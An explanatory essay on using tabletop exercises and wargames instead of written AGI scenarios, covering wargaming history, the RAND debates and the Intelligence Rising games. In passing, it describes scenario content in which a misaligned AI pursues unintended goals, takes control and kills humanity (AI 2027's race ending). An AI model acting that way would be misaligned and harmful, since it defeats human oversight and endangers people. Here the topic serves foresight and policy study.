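# Tabletop exercises and wargames as alternatives to written AGI scenarios

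## What an AI wargame is and how it differs from a written scenario

An AI wargame is an exercise in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes an AI system, and decide what each does as the technology advances. A written scenario presents the same kinds of events as a story, and its writers decide every move. People use both to think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. There are no records of how a government behaves when a rival is about to build such a system, so anyone preparing for that moment has to invent the circumstances.

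NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which human players make decisions and respond to the consequences. The players must also face some obstacle, such as an opponent, a shortage of money or a lack of information. Under this definition, a wargame need not involve a war, but a simulation in which software makes every decision doesn't qualify.

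*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes games of several sizes. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt, say what they would do and discuss why; their choices usually have no consequences. A tabletop exercise, or TTX, lasts some hours, and one or two people can run it. A full-scale wargame takes several days, sometimes more than a week, and needs months of planning and a large staff. The AI games discussed most are tabletop exercises. Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues study, ran for almost 200 hours over 43 sessions, or about four and a half hours each.

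### Origins

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) begins its history of wargaming in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army. Other armies copied it for training and to test plans. In 1905 the British major general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to need 42 ships and seven days to carry the army across the Channel. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany had won before the British could help. Britain reworked its mobilisation plans afterwards.

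By the 1960s analysts were also running games about nuclear catastrophes, and the method then spread into civilian policy. RAND, the American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, has used games to study drug policy and urban planning. The written scenario also has roots at RAND, where the strategist Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. In this method, planners describe several plausible futures and prepare for them, without having to believe that any one is likely. The oil company Shell made the technique famous in business by using it to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

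According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, role-play about AI strategy began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried out a free-form exercise with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) reported more than 30 events since then, with 3 to 70 participants each. Intelligence Rising grew out of those sessions.

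### One turn of a game

Suppose three teams sit at separate tables and play the US government, the Chinese government and an American AI company. The designers have fixed the starting state: the date, what AI can do, who owns how much compute (the hardware and processing power for training and running AI), and how the actors relate to one another. In this invented game, it is January 2028, the company uses its newest model for most of its programming, and Chinese developers are six months behind.

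The facilitator, who runs the game and narrates events, announces that the first turn will cover six months. The teams negotiate for 15 minutes. Then each team writes down one public action and one secret action without seeing the others' choices. The American team publicly proposes a treaty on safety testing and secretly arranges early access to the company's models for the military. The Chinese team publicly announces a national research programme and secretly orders its intelligence services to steal the company's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. The company publicly promises to delay its next release and secretly moves half its compute to automating its own research.

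The facilitator now has to adjudicate, that is, decide what each action achieves. The announcements and the military's access are simply approved, but the theft is less certain. The facilitator judges that the company's security leaves the thieves four chances in ten, rolls a ten-sided die, and gets a three, so the theft succeeds. The facilitator quietly tells the Chinese team, but tells the company only that its engineers have noticed odd network traffic. The facilitator then describes the world of July 2028 to the whole room, leaving out the stolen weights, and the next turn starts from there. The Americans go into treaty talks believing in a six-month lead that no longer exists. Had the die shown an eight, the theft would have failed, and the same people with the same plans would have been on another branch, one of the several courses of events that could follow from that starting state.

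The examples of adjudication in NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook range from an expert's judgement to fixed rules like those of a board game, with agreement among the players and computer models in between. Organisers often mix these methods. Large games may have a "white cell", a person or group whose only role is to adjudicate, which helps when players might distrust a facilitator who rules alone.

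### AI 2027

The best-known written scenario about AGI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The authors chose everything that happens in the story, including its two endings. It begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over more and more AI research. Late in 2027, OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the story splits. In the race ending, the company keeps going, and AI takes control and kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, it slows down and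 rebuilds its systems under closer oversight, and people stay in charge.

They labelled the story a "best guess" and warned that the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in their story.

### Who decides what

A game and a written scenario can begin from the same facts and cover the same years. They differ in who settles five matters.

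| | Written scenario | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Authors | Designers, though players sometimes choose their roles |
| Pace of technology | Authors | Designers' rules or the facilitator's narration; players can push it up or down |
| Each actor's choices | Authors, who know every secret | Players, who know only part of the situation |
| Consequences | Authors | Facilitator, rules, dice or a mixture |
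| Stopping point | Authors | Mostly the clock and the facilitator |

Players mainly affect the third row, and a passage from *AI 2027* illustrates what changes there. In the story's mid-2026, Chinese leaders wonder whether to steal OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one, knowing that a theft will probably make the company tighten its security. *AI 2027* presents the dilemma fairly, then has China wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Shortly before that theft, the US President considers options as drastic as nationalising OpenBrain, but he holds off and only adds some security requirements to a contract, which come too late to stop the Chinese. Another team playing China might have stolen Agent-1 early. The Americans would then have weighed the same options after a theft instead of before one, having lost a weaker model and perhaps with time to secure the next one.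 The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for why a lone author has trouble coming up with the choices another team would make.

A written scenario can have many branches, as a wargame can, but each branch has an author who decides what every actor does. For example, one early adviser on *AI 2027* wrote an alternate branch, and the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario.

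The organisers largely decide the other four rows, so a game is also partly an authored work. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise starts in the April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen the weights. The organisers start there because they regard it as the last point in their story that comes close to a robust prediction. That is a sensible place to hand over to players, but the exercise can't provide evidence about whether China would manage the theft, because every session begins after it.

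The assumed pace of technology shapes a game just as much. In the early role-plays that Avin and colleagues describe, a game had four to eight turns of one or two years each, and dramatic advances had to fit into that span. They acknowledge that this assumes fairly rapid progress, on which experts disagree. They chose a fast timeline because role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, because it makes sessions more engaging, and because decision-makers will need the practice if transformative AI does come within decades. They pointed out this bias to players in every debrief. The turn in which an AI crisis occurs is not evidence of when to expect one in reality.

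An organiser's opinion is hardest to see in the consequences row. Avin and colleagues write that in their unstructured games the results of actions depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how things work. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators in wargames generally can become a "dominant player". In the invented turn above, the facilitator gave the thieves a four in ten chance of success. A facilitator with a lower opinion of corporate security might have given them nine in ten. Over thirty sessions, the second facilitator would see China steal the weights almost every time it tried, and might report this as a recurring pattern of play, even though the players chose only to attempt the theft and the facilitator set the odds.

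Wargames and written scenarios also inform each other. The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of participants, in writing *AI 2027*, and its exercise now takes its starting situation from the finished story. If a session ends much as *AI 2027* does, the agreement is weaker evidence for that outcome than it would be if the exercise and the story had been developed independently.

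### What a game is for

How far the players' decisions can be relied on as evidence depends on what the organisers designed the game to do. Elizabeth Bartels, a gaming researcher at RAND, set out four uses of games in policy work, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A system exploration game shows how experts think a problem works. Specialists in chips, espionage and diplomacy might play the turn above so that the organisers could see where they disagree about the situation. An alternative conditions game compares decisions under different circumstances. The organisers could run that turn twice, once with strong security at the company and once with weak security, to see whether the American team behaves differently. In an innovation game, players look for options that no existing plan contains. In an evaluation game, organisers measure what players do against a standard, such as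 an official procedure for responding to a theft.

All four uses produce information for people outside the game. A fifth use, teaching, benefits the players themselves. Lawfare lists teaching alongside exploration and analysis as one of the main applications of wargaming. NATO Allied Command Transformation divides wargames into learning games, which give players experience, and analytic games, which give a sponsor information. Most games do some of each, but the UK Ministry of Defence quotes 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College that designers do better to choose one as the main objective.

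Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game. A teacher usually knows the lesson in advance and designs the game to convey it. Bartels observes that the simplest classroom games place students in a world made entirely by the teacher, with little room for their own understanding of the subject. Freer role-plays leave more room, but players may come away with wrong beliefs that the play has strongly reinforced, and a vivid game does not prevent this and may make it worse.

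Teaching games also differ in who plays, because they are meant for people who have something to learn. Avin and colleagues found that many players in the early AI role-plays had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but lacked this for technology chief executives or heads of AI laboratories. If a player learned the role from a briefing sheet an hour ago, their choices reflect the sheet more than how a real executive would act. Organisers of teaching games also tend to record less, because they mainly want to know whether the players understood the material.

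Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that Intelligence Rising, whatever its main purpose, lets players attempt almost anything and so remains useful for exploring plausible futures. This seems right for single moves. If a player invents a treaty clause or a form of sabotage that nobody had considered, the idea is worth examining wherever it came from. But it is harder to draw conclusions from how often an outcome occurs, even in games designed for research. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and Bartels (2016), in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, advises sponsors to learn from games rather than try to prove things with them. If thirty classes in a row ended in an arms race, the actors' incentives might have driven them there, or the designer might have set out to teach that races are dangerous and written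 the rules accordingly. Counting the endings would not separate these explanations, though changing one rule and playing again might.

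## The argument that players find what an author misses

Thomas Schelling, who won the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, developed the free-form political game at RAND in the mid-1950s, with some help from his colleague William Jones. In a 1987 chapter, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", he argued that such games could do something a good analyst could not, because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *A person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020). He set aside most of the usual reasons for playing, such as that games hold people's attention and let officials try out policies they wouldn't yet want to propose in earnest, or criticise their own governments while playing foreigners. Schelling thought these benefits important, but they don't show that ordinary analysis couldn't reach the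 same results.

Schelling called this an impossibility theorem. It is plainly true, but alone it proves little about games. It applies to every player as much as to an author, and a friend reading a draft might also supply the missing idea. The case for games also requires that an opponent be an unusually good source of such ideas. Opponents know different things from the author, want a different ending, and gain by finding whatever the author has overlooked.

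The American military exercise Millennium Challenge, held in 2002, is a well-known example. The Blue team, playing the United States, had studied the Red team's forces and communications for months, and according to Washingtonian its leaders believed they had accounted for every possible move. Red's commander then sent his attack orders by motorcycle courier, shouts from minarets and Second World War-style light signals, none of which Blue had planned for. More study might not have helped, since Blue's leaders already thought they had covered everything.

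### What an opponent adds

Part of what players contribute is knowledge. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, imagined a game about a dispute between two South American countries, with experts on both teams. The valuable result would be an interaction between domestic politics, economics and military limits that "no one specialist had foreseen". An AI game could work the same way. Suppose the American team orders chipmakers to remotely disable every advanced chip that Chinese companies use. A chip designer points out that the chips already sold have no such switch. A diplomat adds that many of them are in rented data centres in Malaysia, whose government will want something in return for closing them. The American team now has to negotiate with Malaysia, which neither expert would have predicted alone.

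An author could also interview both experts or put them on a panel. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, suggests that a panel may produce less because panels that advise governments need consensus, so they tend to water down their statements. They also avoid guessing what particular governments or companies will do, because that is likely to offend somebody in the room. Players can make those guesses in role, especially if the organisers promise not to attribute remarks.

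Conflicting incentives also help players find what an author misses. Suppose an author writes a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, and wants it to work in the story. A player whose job is to keep an AI company ahead looks for gaps in the text. The treaty doesn't mention running models that already exist, so the player uses the company's idle chips to run thousands of copies of its current model as researchers. Avin and colleagues argue that such surprising moves rarely appear without an adversary. They also cite a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to play. Roles evidently change what people notice, which helps players find options but distorts their estimates.

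Hidden and simultaneous moves produce events that no one in the story intended. In the games Jones describes, teams sit in separate rooms, move at the same time and learn only what their actor would know. Suppose the American team offers China a six-month halt in training. In the same turn the Chinese team, sure that the Americans will never stop, orders its companies to pool their chips in one national project. The offer reaches Beijing on the day the project begins, and the Americans have to decide whether the project is China's answer. An author could write that coincidence but has little reason to think of it, because an author who knows about the offer naturally makes China respond to it.

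Jones, incidentally, preferred simultaneous moves because they save the players' time. He thought that alternating turns made for a more focused game.

Players also misread each other. Schelling's 1987 chapter treats the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 largely as a message, since President Kennedy thought that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, ignored words and had "to see you move". But moves can mislead as easily as words. In a game, an American AI company might stop publishing test results because its safety staff want time to check them. The Chinese team, seeing only the silence, might conclude that the company is hiding a breakthrough and speed up its own work. If American policy researchers are playing China, their mistake is evidence that the silence is ambiguous, but much weaker evidence of how officials in Beijing would read it.

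Authors can get some of these benefits without a game, for example by consulting chip designers or paying someone to look for holes in a draft treaty. But they can't keep secrets from themselves or misunderstand their own signals, so those effects require at least two people who don't share everything they know.

### The 1964 exchange at RAND

In 1964 Robert Levine wrote down his doubts about crisis games, and Schelling and Jones answered him. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), the drafts circulated in RAND's internal mail, and Levine published them as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he felt the issues were still relevant.

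Levine doubted that games produce knowledge at all. He feared that players who spend hours inside one course of events would come to think it probable just because it was more vivid than the ones they hadn't played. He also called the material "ersatz history" acted out by "ersatz people", because the scenario departs from real events and the players differ from the leaders they imitate. He thought these biases damaged games even as a source of hypotheses. He also expected people to misuse the results. Some readers will probably take a game's outcome for a confirmed policy conclusion if the report's wording allows it.

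RAND's early games support the worry that players are poor stand-ins for real decision-makers. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes political-military games that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists created in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who saw only one group's games would have formed a very different idea of how a nuclear crisis goes from someone who saw only the other's. *Wargame players dont know that they dont know* (2019) cites research that people cannot work out how they would have behaved with different information, even when they have an incentive to get it right. If so, even a real national security adviser playing that role in a game set in 2030 is an unreliable guide to their own future decisions.

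Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by recommending that designers start from current news and add only future equipment. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still exist in 1970. He claimed only that he could think of worse ways to plan future forces than with such games, such as refighting the last war.

He was right about both disputes, but his defence applies poorly to AGI. In 1985 he advised setting a game between six months and two years ahead, because later situations would be unfamiliar to the players. The early AI role-plays covered between 4 and 16 years. By the last turns, players might be deciding what to do about a system more capable than any adviser they had ever had, and following the news would not have prepared them for that decision.

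Schelling replied by defining a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows the other's plans or has all of the other's information. He argued that only this arrangement produces real bargaining, bluffing and misunderstanding, and that one team working together can't reproduce it. He compared the problem to a picture with a hidden face. The artist put the face there and can't stop seeing it, so the only way to learn how hard it is to find is to show the picture to someone else.

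*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI system is misaligned. A writer who knows this is badly placed to judge how suspicious the system's behaviour would look to a busy executive who doesn't. An organiser could give the scenario's test results to players acting as the company team, without saying whether the system is safe, and see what they conclude.

The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. By 1985 Jones himself called the findings of free-form games "suggestive only" and wanted organisers to test them against real-life expertise. Schelling had been more ambitious about simpler and more formal games. In *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* (1961), he noted that his proposal conflicted with the views of Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann on whether games can yield empirical evidence. For crisis games, though, the remaining dispute was about hypotheses,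 and here Levine seems to have gone too far. If a player finds a loophole in a treaty, a lawyer can check that it exists, whoever the player was. Levine's doubt has more force against a claim such as "the president would have refused", which nobody can check.

### When role-play suits a problem

Edward Parson, who worked mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, asked which problems justify the trouble of a game. The effects of some policies depend on how others respond, a difficulty he called strategic uncertainty. When very many people respond through a market, an analyst can often project the total without considering anyone's strategy. But the results of an American carbon tax depend partly on what OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, decides, and the results of a fuel-economy rule depend on a few carmakers. Formal models handle such choices poorly, since they usually just assume them,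 for example that every country cuts its emissions by 20%.

As Avin and colleagues report his 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?", Parson recommended role-play where the stakes are high enough to justify the investment and the problem is too complex for standard decision-making procedures. He gave three more specific conditions:

- The main outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors.
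- The options open to those actors are ambiguous or poorly known.
- Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

Avin and colleagues add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: people expect large changes, and the decision-makers are in conflict. When changes are small, a forecaster can extrapolate from past cases instead.

Competition over AGI fits all five fairly well. A handful of companies and governments make the choices that matter most, and nobody has a full list of what a government might do on learning that a rival is months from superintelligence. But Jones also required that the organisers already know something about the actors' nature and working norms. They do for the US government and large companies, but not for a misaligned superintelligence, so a person playing one has no record of past conduct to draw on.

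Meeting the conditions also doesn't make a game's results true. According to the summary in *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), Parson considered games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't easily repeat them under controlled conditions. He also doubted their use for teaching decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem, since that assumes the designers understand it better than the players. He thought games were most valuable for prompting new ideas, and saw some promise in using them to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge. For both uses, he thought a critical debriefing was essential so that players could challenge the design. Avin and colleagues use their debriefing to reveal any secrets and collect disagreements with the facilitator's rulings.

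### One path among many

Any account of the future that follows one storyline runs into simple arithmetic. Take a story that rests on five choices: China steals a model, the president declines to nationalise the company that built it, the company goes on training, its staff report signs of misalignment, and the board votes to continue anyway. Suppose that the choices are independent and that the author is a good forecaster, who picks an option with an 80% chance of being right each time. The chance that the whole story comes true is

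0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33%.

If an author picks the most likely outcome for each of five choices, and each pick has an 80% chance of being right, there is still a 67% chance that at least one is wrong. With ten such choices, the chance that the whole story is right drops to 11%. The choices don't have to be independent for this to hold, as long as the 80% is each pick's chance of being right given that the story has held so far. The result changes if the 80% is instead each pick's overall chance and the choices are linked. For example, if one trait of the president determined all five choices, the whole story could be up to 80% likely.

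If each choice has just two options, there are 32 possible paths, and the author's is still the most likely. The five paths that differ from it in exactly one place each have a chance of about 8%, or 41% combined, so the author is more likely to get exactly one choice wrong than none. A policy that works only if all five choices go as written would work in a third of cases, and readers may lose sight of the rest. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns about anchoring, in which an initial estimate becomes the basis for all later ones, and says it is more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

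One play of a game also follows a single path. The author can at least aim for the most likely path, whereas a session goes wherever that day's players take it. If the players chose with exactly the probabilities above, two separate groups would follow the same path only about 15% of the time. An organiser who ran one session could not tell whether it had followed the 33% path or a far rarer one.

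Running more sessions helps, but slowly. The organiser would need nine sessions to have a better than even chance of seeing a particular path that has an 8% chance of occurring in each. An author who has already thought of that path can write it up in an afternoon.

### The case for writing

Authors have more time than players. In the games Jones describes, a team gets three or four hours for each move, and he warns that the resulting papers are hasty and often ambiguous. Someone writing a scenario can spend months working out how many chips a training run needs and checking that the number fits the electricity supply in another chapter. If a reviewer finds a mistake, the author can correct it and rework everything that followed from it. A facilitator who misjudges something in the first turn can't easily take it back in the fourth, because everyone has built on it. Authors can also publish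 their sources and calculations with the story, so a reader who rejects the ending can find the assumption that led to it.

Outside experts can take part without playing roles. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, held structured feedback sessions on its AI scenarios with an independent group of experts and compared notes informally with other scenario projects. Authors can also write more than one storyline. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office published in June 2026, combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to make five contrasting futures. It leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can try a policy in each future and see where it fails.

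The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, is the most developed defence of writing as a test. It proposes that anyone with a plan for AGI should try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The project thinks many plans will fail this test, and "Beat China to AGI" may be one of them. If the United States wins by a year, the writer has to decide whether it then sabotages the Chinese projects, sells China access, or simply enjoys the economic growth until China catches up, which the slogan leaves open.

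The project's writers found a gap in their own plan this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had built a superhuman coder. While drafting, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their policy priorities. They did this without an opponent, which doesn't contradict Schelling, because the need for verification followed from things they already believed and working through the steps revealed it. Writing can't as easily supply a fact the writers never knew, or a Chinese objection to the pause that wouldn't occur to them.

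Another of the project's examples depends heavily on which story the author starts from. It puts a law making AI developers liable for harm into the world of *AI 2027*, at the moment when OpenBrain must either continue with a possibly misaligned system or lose its lead to DeepCent. The law makes no difference there. The project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reject this setting, and that liability might look useful in a different one. The test shows whether a policy helps in a given future, but people still have to argue about how likely that future is. Passing is also only a minimum requirement. The project compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which helps weed out unrealistic bids but doesn't mean the firm should get the contract.

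The project acknowledges several drawbacks of written scenarios. An author can't easily write in a story that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell the firm parts from the guesses. Authors may also grow more confident while remaining confused about whatever they glossed over. The project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. In 1964, Levine had made much the same complaint about games. The project's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting states and branches.

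The AI Futures Project advises authors to keep asking, as they draft, whether the world of the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A lone author has to judge this for every actor. The project says its tabletop exercise is useful partly because each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role, which yields stories that are "roughly in equilibrium". One reader objected that real leaders often don't follow their incentives, and pointed to Donald Trump's tariffs. The reader added that a public insult from Xi Jinping would shift American AI policy even if the country's interests stayed the same. The project replied that it used equilibrium only as a check on plans: if a plan needs a major actor to behave against its interests, its author should explain why that actor would. That is a reasonable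 rule for judging plans, but it doesn't answer the objection as it applies to the exercise, because players who faithfully pursue their assigned goals will also leave out a president's impulsive decisions.

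## Facilitators' records: 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Records of play are the best evidence of whether players find what an author would miss. For AI, the first published results come from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the four authors had helped design the game and also ran the sessions, so a reader has to separate the players' decisions from outcomes built into the rules.

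The free-form role-plays that preceded Intelligence Rising let players choose almost any role and action, and Avin and colleagues found that this made patterns hard to identify. In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for five days and produced a structured game, with fixed teams, scores and a chart of future technologies. The designers then built an online version because of the pandemic, and kept using it on laptops and phones when groups began to meet in person again in 2022. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where Avin works, codifying the rules made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. It also gave the designers more control over what could happen.

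### Teams, turns and scores

The usual four teams are the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). By 2025 players could also represent newer companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The designers had tried other actors in the game's free-form years, but teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome.

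Each team has four scores: soft power (persuasion, reputation and law-making), hard power (military strength), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and a budget, which buys staff and influence. Teams also hold units of "AI talent", which represent researchers, data and compute combined.

A turn represents two years. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for players of an early version, allows about 30 minutes per turn and four to six turns per game. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions before learning what the others chose. An action can be anything the players can describe, from a treaty to a blockade, but at least one of the two must be public. The designers set the limit at two to make attention scarce, so a president who uses one action on Taiwan and the other on re-election has none left for AI.

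Each team also assigns its talent, openly or in secret, to projects on a technology tree, a chart in which each discovery makes later ones possible. One of the tree's two lanes covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can reach radically transformative AI (RTAI), the designers' name for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. RTAI can be either a single agent that pursues goals, which the designers call AGI, or a broad collection of separate AI services.

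All teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. New products create "concerns", such as disinformation, that lower the score unless somebody deals with them. Hostile acts also lower it. If it reaches zero, everyone loses. A team can win by getting one of its powers three points ahead of the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn, or by developing RTAI safely.

Dice usually decide whether RTAI is safe. When a team deploys it, the facilitator sets the odds, taking safety research into account, and rolls. If the roll fails, everyone loses. If several teams deploy on the same turn, each gets a separate roll, and every roll must succeed for the ending to be safe. If each team has an 80% chance of passing, the chance of a safe ending is 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three. In the 43 games, more than one team often reached RTAI on the final turn,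 so the risk to the world was often higher than the risk from any one team.

### One turn

In an invented example that uses cards from the players' slides, Alphabet enters the second turn having discovered and published the General Language Model in the first. This gave it a fourth unit of talent and opened two further projects. The product Prompt Continuation adds a point to the budget of the team that develops it, and the capability Automated Propaganda adds a point of soft power.

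Alphabet now puts one unit of talent on the product and three on the next basic discovery. Each unit gives one six-sided die, and a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's three dice give it a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of making the discovery. Tencent can use Alphabet's published result, so it puts its two units on Automated Propaganda, with about a 56% chance of success.

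An election is due at the end of the turn. The American team publicly promises voters a tax on AI companies and secretly asks Alphabet to help with campaign advertising. The Chinese team publicly proposes talks on safety standards and secretly uses its cyber power to try to steal Alphabet's research. Suppose both companies' projects succeed and the theft fails. Tencent gains its point of soft power, and the facilitator describes a wave of disinformation. Neither government has an action left to deal with it, so global stability falls from 7 to 6.

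The facilitator then rolls for the election, adjusting the odds for the disinformation and the state of the economy. The president's party loses. The same players must now represent a president from the other party, who may have no interest in the safety talks.

No player chose to lower stability or replace the president. The rules also account for part of Alphabet's growing advantage, because a fourth die on the same project would raise the chance of success from 70% to 80%.

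### How the facilitators compiled their findings

Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. These counts overlap because two or three of them ran ten of the games together. After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and agreements between states. They did so for 17 of the 43 games (40%). They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

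The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led the collection of findings and hadn't facilitated any of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms to help them remember the games. The three facilitators then separately listed what policymakers needed to know, which events and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. They then sorted the answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard and discussed each group.

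This is a sensible way to combine three people's opinions, but it can't recover details that nobody wrote down. For most games the facilitators relied on memory, with some help from client reports, and the oldest games were almost four years old. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequencies with phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games". The ratings on the 17 forms would have allowed at least rough counts, but the published study doesn't include those ratings.

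Agreement among the three facilitators is also weaker evidence than it looks. They compared notes throughout the period and adjusted small parts of the game in response, so they had plenty of time to arrive at the same view. They acknowledge this, and also that they pushed the stories in particular directions as both designers and facilitators.

### The players

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who work on AI risk. Each had between 20 and 60 participants, who didn't know each other beforehand. The other 38 games were for existing groups, usually with 8 to 12 players. Seven were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, six for student groups, six for training programmes outside universities, four for AI companies, three for academic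 groups, two for insurers and three for other clients. If those 38 games all had the usual number of players, the five conferences supplied between about a fifth and a half of all participants.

In 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. At least 39 games included some such players. The facilitators think this made the games more realistic, and it probably did help players propose technically sensible moves. It also means that few groups were new to the subject. Most heard about the game by word of mouth, in circles already interested in AI strategy and risk.

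The list of client types doesn't include governments, although one of the three "other" clients may have been a government. Google DeepMind, in a text reposted by The Living Library, says people from governments were among the more than 250 who had played, so some officials have taken part, perhaps in mixed groups or later games. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. None of the listed locations is in China, even though half of the usual teams represent Chinese actors.

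### Patterns that came from the rules

When research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game to produce this race. Unless governments regulate or plan ahead, companies get ahead of them and create concerns that the governments then have to handle. A rule in the players' slides adds to the pressure, because every team must assign all its talent every turn. A company can move its researchers to safety work, but it can't leave them idle. The fact that companies raced is therefore no evidence about real companies, though how they raced might be. In most games, states competed through companies by funding them or buying from them, and in "a large minority" they competed directly, often after nationalising a company.

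The designers also set the speed of progress. They later found, to their chagrin, that a timeline faster than their own median forecasts had matched progress up to 2024 surprisingly well. That reflects well on their technology tree, but the players had no part in drawing it, and a written scenario could include a similar tree just as easily.

Government teams reacted slowly. Some of their players were still working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons while companies were pursuing RTAI or automating large numbers of jobs. Global stability typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Players struggled to invent effective regulation, so the facilitators concluded that governments need outside experts early on. But each government team could take only two actions in two years of game time, and had about half an hour to choose them. A real government can pass a law on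 data while its security services worry about a rival's AI. Its leaders also have limited attention, but nobody knows whether two actions is a realistic limit.

A dice roll decides a US election every second turn, so the United States regularly risks losing its strategy. The published rules contain no comparable event for China, which helps to explain why the facilitators found the Chinese side steadier and more predictable. They also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. The extent of the disruption depended on how players portrayed the new president, which varied widely. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". In the game, that sensitivity comes from the scheduled roll and from what the players, mostly British, American and European, expect of each party. The facilitators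 noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

Nationalisation also worked differently in the two countries. When the American team tried to take over a company, the facilitator usually asked for an additional roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The Chinese team did not have to make this roll. The finding that China nationalises more easily therefore only repeats an assumption the designers built into the game, though that assumption may be a fair picture of the two systems.

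### Patterns that needed the players

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Near the end, teams were often surprised to discover that a rival had copied several turns of their work. The rules encouraged theft by giving every team a cyber-power score, secret actions and a way to win through cyber power alone, but they left teams to decide whom to steal from and how. In one of the study's examples, the Chinese government bribes Chinese employees of Western AI companies for research secrets, which uses no cyber power. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

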